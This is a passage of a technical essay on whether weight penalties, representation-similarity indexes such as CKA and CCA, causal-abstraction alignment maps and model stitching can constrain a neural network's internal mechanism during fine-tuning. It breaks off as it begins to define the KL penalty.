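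The distance between path products is of limited use in fine-tuning because it can rise when training merely reorders hidden units. Swapping the two hidden units of A changes the path products from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and raises the distance from the original to 2, even though the path norm stays the same. The framework also doesn't cover attention, so the bound does not apply to current language models.

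### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

So far the hidden units have been linear, and invertible matrices connect any two networks in the fibre except when a·b = 0. Now suppose we put a ReLU on each hidden unit. None of the incoming weights in the table is negative, so all four networks compute max(0, x). The standard symmetries, permutation and positive rescaling, connect A to B but no other pair, so the fibre contains at least three orbits of these symmetries.

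Researchers call the remaining freedom hidden symmetry. Because of it, quotienting out the known symmetries can still leave distinct parameter settings that compute the same function. The path norm is invariant under every standard symmetry of this ReLU network, but it still has an excess of 2 for D.

The example is a special case, because the hidden units of C and D all switch on at the same input, x = 0. Zhao and colleagues report a proof that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has only the standard symmetries if we exclude degenerate cases like this one.

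Even a single unit can have degenerate settings that compute the same function but that no continuous function-preserving transformation connects. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) considers max(0, ax + b), which is zero on every input at both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1). Raising b slightly from 0 makes the output a small positive constant, and no setting near (0, −1) computes that function. A continuous transformation that took (0, 0) to (0, −1) would take nearby settings to nearby settings, so it could not preserve the function at all of them. Only the discontinuous rearrangements in the largest group can connect all the settings that compute the zero function.

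In deeper networks, hidden symmetries can arise without such coincidences, and *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several ways this happens. A unit may never switch on, so small changes to its weights do nothing. Two units in neighbouring layers may never be on together, so the weight between them has no effect. A later layer may set a whole region of activations to zero, erasing differences that earlier weights created there.

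To estimate how common this freedom is, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several network shapes. For each setting, they counted the independent ways in which small weight changes could alter the function, and compared this count with the maximum that the standard symmetries allow. In networks with four layers of weights, 25%, 48% and 66% of settings reached the maximum at widths 5, 10 and 15, with the input dimension equal to the width. With six layers, the figures were 1%, 3% and 5%. When the input was fixed at five dimensions, slightly fewer settings reached the maximum as width increased. These networks were small and untrained, and the sampling method can underestimate the count, so we can't infer from these figures how much hidden freedom a trained language model has.

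Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give an exact description for networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. Excluding special coincidences among the weights, they prove that hidden symmetries occur exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- A unit in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on.
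- A unit in that layer has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off.
- Every unit in that layer has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, negative weights from all the others, and a negative bias.

The last condition lets the first-layer unit change the point at which it switches on. A chain of two units shows how:

max(0, max(0, x) − 1) = max(0, max(0, x + 0.5) − 1.5).

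Both sides equal max(0, x − 1). The inner unit switches on at x = 0 on the left and at x = −0.5 on the right. This difference doesn't affect the output, because the outer unit stays off until x = 1.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues also bound how much of the weight space is free of hidden symmetries. The share is between 84% and 92% with five units in each hidden layer, and between 99.0% and 99.5% with ten. But with ten units in the first layer and 10,000 in the second, it is below 1%, because at least one second-layer unit will almost certainly have weights that all have the same sign.

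Their method can also efficiently test whether two such networks compute the same function, but it does not extend easily to deeper networks. They construct examples with three hidden layers in which all three layers together have a hidden symmetry, but neither pair of neighbouring layers does. A designer therefore can't find the full fibre by examining a network two layers at a time.

### What hidden symmetries mean for penalties

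Even when a penalty is invariant to every known symmetry, hidden symmetries leave it some room to favour a mechanism, but also some room for gaming. If we count each bias as the start of a path, as Gonon and colleagues do, the two sides of the chain above have path norms of 2 and 3. Training could lower the penalty from 3 to 2 by moving the inner unit's switching point, without changing the function. Whether that counts as gaming depends on whether the switching point is part of the mechanism, which the mathematics of the fibre can't settle.

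*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* argues that a measure of complexity should apply to classes of weight settings that represent the same predictor, rather than to individual settings. This makes sense for predicting generalisation, which depends only on outputs, but it is the wrong choice for constraining a mechanism, because a penalty on whole classes has no excess. The paper also restricts its analysis to settings with no unused units and no two units that compute the same feature up to scale. This excludes A, B, C and D, and with them the differences that a path norm can detect.

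If a network has no hidden symmetries, its fibre is a single orbit of permutations and rescalings, so a penalty that is invariant under both has no excess on that fibre. The path norm can favour A over D only because both are exceptional settings. For most networks with one hidden ReLU layer, any other network of the same shape that computes the same function differs only in the order and scale of its units, so it has the same path norm.

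However, a KL penalty in fine-tuning compares outputs only on a finite sample of text, so it can't distinguish between weight settings that give the same outputs on that sample. These settings include the whole fibre and usually many others, including networks that behave differently on other inputs. Any penalty that depends only on the sampled outputs has the same value for all of these settings, even when none of the networks has hidden symmetries.

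## What does the trade-off look like where it can be solved exactly?

A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear steps in between, so the function it computes is the product of those matrices. Such networks are too simple for most practical tasks, but in some cases researchers can write down every weight setting that minimises the loss. They can then work out exactly which internal differences a penalty removes and which it allows.

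### The linear autoencoder

A linear autoencoder uses an encoder W₁ to compress each data point into k hidden activations and a decoder W₂ to rebuild the point from them. Training minimises the squared error ‖X − W₂W₁X‖², where each column of X is now one data point. If the data have more than k coordinates, the network has to discard something, and the error is smallest when it keeps the top k principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.

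Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, compared three losses:

- no penalty: ‖X − W₂W₁X‖²
- product penalty: ‖X − W₂W₁X‖² + λ‖W₂W₁‖²
- sum penalty: ‖X − W₂W₁X‖² + λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)

The product penalty is a function-space penalty, so the first two losses stay the same if we insert any invertible k×k matrix and its inverse between the two layers. The sum penalty measures the two matrices separately, so only rotations and reflections among these changes leave it the same.

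Suppose the data have three uncorrelated coordinates, x₁, x₂ and x₃, whose squares add up to 16, 8 and 1 over the dataset, and k = 2. Without a penalty, the best network reproduces x₁ and x₂ and drops x₃. Its hidden activations could be (x₁, x₂). They could also be (x₁ + x₂, x₂), with a decoder that subtracts the second activation from the first to recover x₁, or any other invertible mixture of x₁ and x₂.

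With the sum penalty, the best network reproduces a fraction 1 − λ/s of each coordinate it keeps, where s is that coordinate's sum of squares. For λ = 4, this is 75% of x₁ and 50% of x₂. One solution has hidden activations of about (0.87x₁, 0.71x₂), and its squared weights add up to 2.5. Adding the second activation to the first, as before, raises the sum to 3.75. Rotating the original activations by 45 degrees instead gives about (0.61x₁ − 0.5x₂, 0.61x₁ + 0.5x₂) and leaves the sum at 2.5. Each hidden unit now responds to both coordinates, but the loss is the same as before the rotation.

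We can still recover the principal directions from the rotated network. The decoder maps the unit circle of hidden activations to an ellipse with its long axis along x₁ and its short axis along x₂. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the circle unchanged, so the ellipse stays the same. A singular value decomposition of the decoder, which splits its matrix into rotations and stretches, finds the axes. Kunin and colleagues prove that this works for any k if the sums of squares along the principal directions all differ and the sums for the directions the network keeps are greater than λ. The network drops any direction whose sum of squares is below λ.

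The ellipse has distinguishable axes only because the penalty shrinks x₂ more than x₁. If the network reproduced both coordinates in full, the weights with the smallest sum of squares would give a circle. So the principal directions can be identified partly because the penalty changes the function, and partly because the penalty's excess rules out decoders that would stretch the ellipse in other ways.

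The product penalty also shrinks the coordinates unequally, to 80% and 67% in this example. We can therefore find the principal directions from W₂W₁, but the decoder alone can still have any shape. Kunin and colleagues trained autoencoders with k = 9 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Only the sum penalty gave a decoder whose singular vectors matched the principal directions.

Kunin and colleagues came to this result through an apparent contradiction. A 2018 paper by Plaut included a theorem that a trained linear autoencoder's decoder gives the principal directions, which can't be true in general without a penalty. When they checked the paper's code, they found that it used the sum penalty, a common default. The theorem was withdrawn after they wrote to Plaut.

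### Unequal penalties on the hidden units

The sum penalty allows rotations because it charges the same rate for every hidden unit. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, gave each unit a different rate, with λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λₖ. If eᵢ and dᵢ are the weights into and out of unit i, the penalty is

λ₁(‖e₁‖² + ‖d₁‖²) + … + λₖ(‖eₖ‖² + ‖dₖ‖²).

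The directions with the most variation need the largest weights, so the penalty is smallest when those weights are on the units with the lowest rates. With λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 6, the best network in the example has hidden activations of about (0.87x₁, 0.5x₂). Rotating them by an angle θ adds 2 sin²θ to the loss, which is zero only when θ is 0° or 180°. Bao and colleagues prove that if λₖ is small enough for the network to keep k directions, the global minima differ only by sign flips of the hidden units, and there are no other local minima.

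A quarter turn swaps the two units, apart from a sign, and adds 2 to the loss, even though swapping units only relabels them. We can predict from the penalty which unit will hold which direction because the designer numbered the units in advance, so this preference doesn't come from the data.

Bao and colleagues also studied nested dropout, which picks a random cut-off in training and rebuilds the data using only the hidden units before it. This pushes the most useful direction into the first unit. Their version averages the loss over all the cut-offs. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the loss at any cut-off, so nested dropout fixes the rotation but leaves each unit's scale free, the opposite of the sum penalty.

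| Loss | Changes to the hidden layer that remain free | Adjustable numbers when k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Any invertible matrix | 400 |
| Product penalty | Any invertible matrix | 400 |
| Sum penalty | Rotations and reflections | 190 |
| Averaged nested dropout | Rescaling of each unit | 20 |
| Unequal penalties | Sign flips | 0 |

### Slow convergence

A penalty can favour a single solution and still have little effect on training. When the rates in the example are 4 and 6, a small step that lengthens the first unit's weights raises the loss 24 times as much as an equal step that rotates the hidden layer. The low-loss solutions therefore form a narrow circular valley. Gradient descent quickly reaches the floor, then moves slowly along it towards the favoured rotation.

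The condition number of the Hessian, its largest curvature divided by its smallest, measures how severe this problem is. Bao and colleagues prove that at a global minimum it is greater than

2(k − 1)(σ₁² − σₖ²)·[(σ₂² − σₖ²) + … + (σₖ₋₁² − σₖ²)] / (σ₁²σₖ²),

where σᵢ² is the variance along the i-th principal direction. This holds even for the best choice of rates, which would require knowing the variances in advance. For ten directions with variances 10, 9, …, 1, the formula gives about 580. For twenty directions with variances 20, 19, …, 1, it gives about 6,200.

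Bao and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments. On MNIST with k = 20, gradient descent with momentum was slow to align the hidden units with the principal directions. Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight, was faster. On artificial data with 1,000 coordinates, when the hidden layer was large, neither unequal penalties nor nested dropout came close to the right alignment within 50,000 passes through the data, even with Adam.

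The delay was hard to see in the training or validation loss, because the reconstruction error had already fallen. A designer who watched only the loss could conclude that training had finished, even though the hidden layer was still far from the representation the penalty favoured.

Bao and colleagues found a faster method, which adds a small rotation of the hidden layer to each training step. The rotation doesn't change the reconstruction error. They showed that this update isn't the gradient of any loss function, so no penalty could produce it.

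### Four sets of solutions

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer linear networks with any inputs and targets, including autoencoders, whose targets are their own inputs. The networks had enough hidden units that the hidden layer didn't limit what they could compute. Braun, Grant and Saxe started from all the weight settings with the lowest possible training error, then asked which remain when we minimise one more quantity.

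| Set of solutions | Quantity also minimised | Representation of the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed up to rotation or reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed up to rotation or reflection |

General linear solutions all fit the training data equally well but can compute different functions. Minimising ‖W₂W₁‖² selects one of these functions, and the least-squares solutions are all the weight settings that compute it (its fibre). This fixes the network's output on inputs unlike the training data, but doesn't further constrain how the network represents the training inputs.

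For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and the training data are (1, 0) → 1 and (0, 1) → 0. The only linear function that fits both examples is f(x) = x₁. The network can compute it with hidden activations (x₁, c·x₂) and a readout (the second weight matrix) that uses only the first unit. The constant c can take any value, and it affects what the hidden layer stores about x₂ but not ‖W₂W₁‖², which is always 1. The other two penalties both equal 2 + c², so minimising either gives c = 0 and removes the unused information.

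To illustrate how much freedom the first two sets leave, Braun and colleagues used a network that learned where 16 items belong in a hierarchy of categories. The correct labels for a pea, for example, include "alive" and "plant" but not "animal". They found a solution whose hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant. The inner products between the items' activations had a clear structure, but it didn't match the hierarchy.

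The representation has to keep the information the readout needs, so it isn't completely free. If the network also mixes irrelevant information into the part of the hidden layer that determines the output, the readout must be able to cancel it.

With either of the more restrictive penalties, the training data fully determine the inner products, so they are the same for every solution. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. Minimum representation-norm solutions reproduced the hierarchy, with larger inner products for items closer together in it. Minimum weight-norm solutions combined the hierarchy with the similarities between the inputs.

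For minimum representation-norm solutions, the matrix of inner products between hidden activations is the square root of the corresponding matrix for the outputs. We can therefore calculate the representation from the outputs, up to rotation or reflection. Because the penalty determines which representation the network learns, a designer who wants the network to keep information about x₂, for instance, would need a different penalty.

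This penalty measures activations only on the training inputs, so it does not constrain the network's response to input directions absent from them. If we remove the second training example above, the network can respond to x₂ in any way without raising the penalty. Minimising the weight norms removes this freedom. The two penalties have the same solutions when the inputs are whitened, meaning their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

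### Input noise and weight noise

Braun and colleagues also asked whether useful properties of a network would lead it to a task-specific representation. Low error on new data does not, because it depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁.

Robustness to input noise doesn't either. If independent random noise with variance s² is added to every input coordinate, the expected training loss is

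constant + (s²/2)·‖W₂W₁‖².

Only least-squares solutions minimise this. In the two-input example, every value of c gives the same function and so the same sensitivity to input noise. Kunin and colleagues likewise note that training a linear autoencoder to remove noise from its inputs amounts to using the product penalty.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. With P training examples, and with the noise in the two matrices scaled suitably, the expected loss is

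constant + (1/2P)·(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²).

Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this. In the example, the readout normally gives zero weight to the second hidden unit, whose activation is c·x₂. Noise in the readout makes that weight small and random instead, so some of c·x₂ reaches the output, and the error grows with c. Weight noise can therefore distinguish networks that compute the same function, so a penalty could be based on it.

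If the inputs are whitened and both kinds of noise are present, the solutions with the smallest weight norms are best. For other inputs, the two kinds of noise interact, and Braun and colleagues don't give a general description.

### Reshaping a nonlinear network

To test whether nonlinear networks have similar freedom, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on MNIST. They then changed its weights so that its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring its predicted class for every training image to stay the same.

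Keeping the predicted classes fixed is a much weaker constraint than keeping the function fixed, because the network's output scores and its predictions on other images could still change. The experiment shows that a penalty that checks only predicted classes on the training set would constrain the hidden layer very little, but it doesn't show that the fibre of the original network contains a picture of two elephants.

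Braun and colleagues then tested four changes that keep the outputs on the training data exactly the same:

- rescaling each hidden unit
- adding hidden units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights
- duplicating each hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies
- adding input weights that have no effect on any training image, for example from pixels that are always black

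Changes of this kind were enough to produce inner products that no longer reflected the task. The first three leave the network's function unchanged on every input, so they can't alter its response to input noise. Only the fourth change made the networks more sensitive to this noise.

Weight noise reversed the results. Test error rose faster in the rescaled, enlarged and duplicated networks than in the originals, while the extra input weights had no effect. Duplication did less harm than the other changes because some of the noise averaged out between copies. With almost no noise, none of the four changes increased the test error.

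These results agree with the linear theory, but adding or duplicating units also gives the noise more weights to disturb. In the linear calculation, weight noise adds a term proportional to the number of hidden units, whatever those units represent. The rescaled networks had the same number of units as the originals, so they give better evidence that the difference came from the weights themselves. Braun and colleagues added the noise after training, so the experiment doesn't show that training with weight noise would produce a task-specific representation.

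### What does not carry over from linear networks

Nobody has a complete list of solutions for general nonlinear networks, even with two layers. The four changes on MNIST are only the ones Braun and colleagues knew how to make, so there may be others that weight noise would not detect.

A weight penalty also leaves a different kind of freedom in ReLU networks. A ReLU layer rules out most rotations, so "fixed up to rotation" has no direct counterpart. Most networks with one hidden ReLU layer have only the standard symmetries, so minimising the squared weights fixes the scale of every unit and leaves only the order of the units free. The extra freedom on MNIST came from adding units, or from requiring the outputs or predicted classes to match only on the training images.

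In the linear autoencoder with unequal penalties, every local minimum is a global minimum, so gradient descent can reach the favoured solution if it runs long enough. A nonlinear network may instead stop at a worse local minimum, and then we can't infer what it learned from the representation the penalty favours.

Linear networks also leave out much of what researchers mean by a mechanism. Their hidden layers can differ in what information they hold and in which coordinates, but every layer just multiplies its input by a matrix. Nothing in these networks corresponds to the difference between sorting a list and counting its entries, so we can't use the theorems to predict which of those two mechanisms a weight penalty would favour.

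## How much invariance can a comparison of internal representations bear before it says nothing?

Outside linear networks, we usually can't calculate which representation a penalty will favour. But we can record a layer's activations and compare them with a target, such as the reference model's activations in LDIFS. The designer must then decide which transformations of the activations the comparison should ignore. Each comparison in this table ignores everything the ones above it ignore, and more.

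| Transformations ignored | Example | What still counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | LDIFS | The activation of every unit on every input |
| Permutations | Pairing up similar units, then comparing them | The same activations, but not the order of the units |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | Linear CKA | Relative distances between inputs |
| All invertible linear maps | Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Which quantities a linear readout can compute |
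| All invertible maps | Mutual information | Which inputs have identical activations |

CCA finds combinations of units in one representation that correlate with combinations of units in the other. Mutual information measures how much knowing one representation reduces uncertainty about the other.

### Ignoring every invertible linear map

A comparison can reasonably ignore all invertible linear maps, because the next layer's weights can undo them. However, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity index with this much invariance can't distinguish between representations when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs.

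Suppose there are n inputs and p units, with p ≥ n. Let H and K be two n×p representations of rank n, meaning that no input's activations are a linear combination of the others'. Let s(H, Z) be the similarity of H to a third representation Z, and suppose that s(HA, Z) = s(H, Z) for every invertible A. Then s(H, Z) = s(K, Z). The proof takes four steps:

1. Add p − n rows to H to make an invertible p×p matrix H′. This is always possible because the rows of H are linearly independent. Extend K to K′ in the same way.
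2. Let A = H′⁻¹K′, which is invertible because both factors are.
3. Then H′A = K′. The first n rows of this equation are HA = K.
4. Therefore s(H, Z) = s(HA, Z) = s(K, Z).

For example, suppose a layer with three units gives a cat the activations (1, 0, 0), a dog (0.9, 0.1, 0) and a truck (0, 0, 1). Another network has the same activations for the cat and the truck but puts the dog at (0, 0.1, 0.9), next to the truck. Both activation matrices have rank 3, so an invertible linear map turns one into the other, and the index doesn't distinguish the network that puts the dog near the cat from the one that puts it near the truck.

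Many indexes first subtract each unit's average activation, which reduces the maximum rank to n − 1. The same argument then applies to any two representations of that rank.

A penalty that is invariant to every invertible linear transformation of a layer can fail in training because penalties are usually computed on small batches. If the layer has 4,096 units and the batch has 2,000 tokens, the penalty has the same value for almost every representation, so its gradient is zero. With more inputs than units the penalty can work, but it still depends only on which quantities a linear readout can compute from the layer, not on how strongly the layer represents them.

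### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed an index that ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, called linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). After subtracting each unit's average from H and H₀, it is

CKA(H, H₀) = ‖HᵀH₀‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H₀ᵀH₀‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the cosine of the angle between HHᵀ and H₀H₀ᵀ, the two tables of inner products between inputs, if we treat each table as one long vector. It equals 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other.

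They chose invariance to rotations partly because of how networks learn. With the usual random starting weights, rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the distribution of paths that training can take, but stretching them in one direction does. They found that the activations of networks trained from different random starts vary strongly in similar directions, and an index invariant to stretching would lose this information.

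The test of the index used ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from a different random start. For each layer of one copy, the test checked whether the most similar layer of another copy was the corresponding one.

| Index | Transformations ignored | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Linear HSIC (CKA without the denominator) | Rotations and reflections | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | 99.3% |
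| Linear regression | All invertible linear maps, for one of the two representations | 45.4% |
| CCA | All invertible linear maps | 1.4% or 10.6%, depending on how the correlations are averaged |

Ignoring uniform scaling greatly improved the matching, but ignoring all invertible linear maps made it very poor. In this test, the best index had an intermediate amount of invariance.

The result didn't carry over to transformers trained to translate, for which every index did fairly well. CCA matched 85% to 95% of layers and linear CKA 74% to 96%, depending on where in the layer Kornblith and colleagues took the activations. They used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of units in a layer, so the theorem didn't apply. CCA still didn't detect a consistent difference in scale between the attention layers and the other layers.

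### When CKA and function disagree

A measure that finds corresponding layers can still miss a change in what a network does. CKA weights each direction according to how much the activations vary along it, but the next layer may rely heavily on a direction with little variation.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units. After we subtract the averages, the squares of their activations add up to 1 for h₁ and 0.01 for h₂. The network's output is 10h₂, so it depends only on the unit with less variation. Consider two changes to this network:

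- Multiply h₂ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The output stays the same, but CKA with the original falls to 0.71.
- Set h₂ to zero. The output is now the same for every input, but CKA is 0.99995.

If the penalty were 1 − CKA, fine-tuning could erase everything the output depends on and incur a penalty of 0.00005, while a harmless rescaling would incur a penalty of 0.29.

Making CKA invariant to separate rescalings of the units as well would not fix this. An index invariant to both rotations and these rescalings must be invariant to every invertible linear map, for the same reason as in the four-weight network, so the theorem applies again.

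Kornblith and colleagues describe a gradual way to move between CCA and CKA. If the squared activations along a direction add up to v, the index replaces v with v/(v + κ). When κ is zero, every direction with any variation counts equally, and the index ignores all invertible linear maps. As κ grows, the index approaches linear CKA. For the two changes above, it gives:

| Change | Effect on output | κ = 0 | κ = 0.01 | Linear CKA |
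|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale h₂ and its outgoing weight | None | 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Set h₂ to zero | Output no longer depends on the input | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.99995 |

With κ = 0.01, the harmful change gets the lower score, as it should. But I chose that value knowing how much h₂ varied, and the designer of a real penalty may not know which directions matter. Kornblith and colleagues decided against using κ in their comparisons because it would take a lot of work to tune and would make "similarity" more ambiguous.

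According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), both Ding and colleagues (2021) and Hayne and colleagues (2024) found that, in practice, indexes of this kind can miss changes that greatly affect a network's performance and react to changes that don't affect it.

We can still learn something about function from high alignment. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses a measure of the same kind as CKA to bound the error from feeding one model's representation into another. But the example shows that any such bound based on CKA must also account for how strongly the next layer amplifies directions with little variation.

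### Comparing a network with an algorithm

A designer might instead compare the network with an algorithm, such as one that sorts a list and checks the result. One way to do this is causal abstraction, in which researchers change an intermediate value in the network, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and check whether the outputs still agree.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used a task with four input vectors. The answer is "yes" if the statements x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. One algorithm checks each statement separately, then compares the results. To test whether a network implements it, we can:

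1. run the network on one input where x₁ = x₂ and another where x₁ ≠ x₂
2. take the part of the second input's activations that supposedly records whether x₁ = x₂, and copy it into the run on the first input
3. finish that run and check whether the answer has flipped, as the algorithm predicts

The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

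To make a swap, we need to know which part of the activations holds each variable. An alignment map is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and we assign some of these coordinates to each variable. We swap those coordinates, then use the inverse map to return to ordinary activations. If the map leaves the activations unchanged, each variable must have its own units. If it is a rotation, each variable must have its own directions. If it can be any invertible function, the network could store the variables in almost any form.

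### Why unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted alignment maps, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
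- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Some alignment map then gives perfect agreement for every swap of values that real inputs can produce. Roughly, this works because the activations identify the input, so the map can calculate the algorithm's variables and store them in the coordinates we assigned to them. After a swap, the inverse map can choose activations that make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's output. Agreement can therefore be perfect even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

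If Sutter and colleagues' assumptions held for Sun and Toneva's list-checking transformers, an unrestricted map could align a network that sorts with an algorithm that counts. Collecting more data wouldn't prevent this, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem holds even for infinitely many inputs, whereas Kornblith's theorem stops applying once there are more inputs than units.

In practice, researchers have to train the map, so Sutter and colleagues tested how well this works, using reversible neural networks as flexible maps. On the task with four vectors, rotations gave much lower accuracy at the third layer of a trained network than at earlier layers, which might suggest that the variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. Flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

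The next experiment tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Ana and Ben had lunch, and Ben gave the bill to", where the right continuation is "Ana". The algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear, then picks the name to output. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had finished training.

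The networks with random weights couldn't solve the tasks, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The results suggest the alignment maps had learned part of the task themselves. Even rotations sometimes gave higher accuracy than the model did alone, so restricting the map to rotations doesn't fully prevent this.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the right map from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Their trained maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low on sentences with names that weren't in the training data. For one algorithm for the four-vector task, accuracy stayed at about 50% even with flexible maps, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.

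Testing on new names might therefore help to separate real alignments from spurious ones, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map could miss variables that the network stores in another form, while allowing any function makes the test meaningless. Too much flexibility would be especially bad in a penalty that rewarded agreement with an algorithm. If a flexible map were trained alongside the network, the penalty could be close to its minimum before the network had learned anything.

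### Stitching together networks that use different cues

Experiments with model stitching show that a comparison can be uninformative even when the map is restricted to linear functions. Researchers join the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver, with a simple trainable layer, usually an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). They train only that layer. If the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver, they often conclude that the two networks represent similar information.

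*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) tested this with networks known to use different information. One sender learned to classify plain colour patches, and one receiver learned to classify greyscale handwritten digits. Smith and colleagues then trained and tested the stitch on plain colour patches, with each colour standing for a digit. The images contained no shapes, but the combined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its usual digits.

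They even replaced the sender with random noise. For each of the ten digits, they picked a random vector and created 6,000 fake representations by adding noise to it. These also stitched successfully into a network that classified digits by shape.

Kornblith's theorem helps explain this. If the representations of each class form a tight cluster, the stitch mainly has to move ten cluster centres to places where the receiver gives the right answers, so even thousands of images act like ten data points. A linear map on a layer with hundreds of units can send ten linearly independent centres to any ten points.

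### Similarity relative to the allowed maps

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define similarity in a way that makes the allowed maps explicit. The designer chooses a set of maps V and finds the one that best predicts representation Z₂ from Z₁. The score is

1 − (mean squared error of the best map in V) / (variance of Z₂).

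They also calculate the score for predicting Z₁ from Z₂ and keep the lower of the two scores. This matters when one representation contains everything in the other and more, because prediction works well in only one direction.

Adding maps to V cannot lower the score, because the best of the old maps is still available. If V contains every function, any two representations that keep all inputs distinct have a score of 1, so a penalty equal to 1 minus the score would be zero for every such pair.

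Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. For every pair, affine maps gave the highest similarity, followed by rotations with uniform scaling, then rotations alone. Among the fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked the score for rotations with uniform scaling (R² = 0.937).

When two representations had a score close to 1, stitching almost always preserved at least 95% of the receiver's accuracy. But stitching also often worked when the score was low, because a classifier needs only the information relevant to its task. A penalty that keeps the whole representation similar can therefore protect information that the current outputs don't depend on, but it also penalises changes that wouldn't affect those outputs.

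On a dataset with 100 classes in 20 broader groups, stitched networks nearly always retained a larger share of the receiver's accuracy on the broad groups than on the individual classes. So a comparison based on outputs can detect more differences when the task requires more detailed outputs.

These experiments covered only image classifiers trained on labelled data and didn't include transformers. Almudévar and Ortega argue that no similarity measure is universal, and that having to choose V is useful because it lets researchers decide what "similar" should mean for their purpose.

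### Changing the inputs instead of the maps

Changing the training images can also make a comparison more sensitive, even if the allowed maps stay the same. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) kept the affine stitch but trained it on images made from noise. For each original training image, they adjusted random noise until the sender's activations almost matched those for the original. They then trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own response to the adjusted noise, and tested the combined network on ordinary images.

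If both networks rely on the same cues, the receiver should also respond to the altered noise as it does to the original image. Otherwise, it will probably respond differently, and the stitch will learn a mapping that fails on ordinary images.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with a sender that recognised images by a single coloured pixel, added to each training image to indicate its class. Its accuracy was barely above chance on images without the pixel. The two networks still appeared highly similar under ordinary stitching into the deeper layers of a normal classifier. With the new method, their agreement quickly fell to chance as more of the sender's layers were used. The method also revealed differences between ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs, which had appeared similar under ordinary stitching.

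The new method doesn't work if the stitch is trained on the correct labels instead of the receiver's responses, because the stitch then gets no information about how the receiver treats the altered noise. There is also no independent measure of how similar two networks are, so Athanasiadis and colleagues had to judge the method by whether its results made sense in cases like the coloured pixel.

Using this method in a fine-tuning penalty would take a lot of compute if the sender were the model being fine-tuned. The altered images depend on the sender's activations, so the designer would have to keep making new images as the model's weights changed. If the frozen reference model were the sender, one set of images would be enough, but it would only test whether the fine-tuned model still treats images as alike when the reference model does. It could miss new cases in which the fine-tuned model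 ignores a difference that the reference model uses.

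## Does holding a model's outputs fixed constrain its mechanism at all?

Any comparison of activations depends on which maps the designer allows. A function-space penalty avoids that choice by comparing only outputs, but it can't favour one mechanism over another with the same outputs. It can still penalise some undesired mechanisms, because matching outputs fixes part of the internal computation, and some mechanisms that match on the inputs the designer checked produce different outputs on other inputs.

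### The KL penalty

For an input x, let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the reference model assigns to the next token y, and let p(y|x) be the trained model's probability. The KL penalty is

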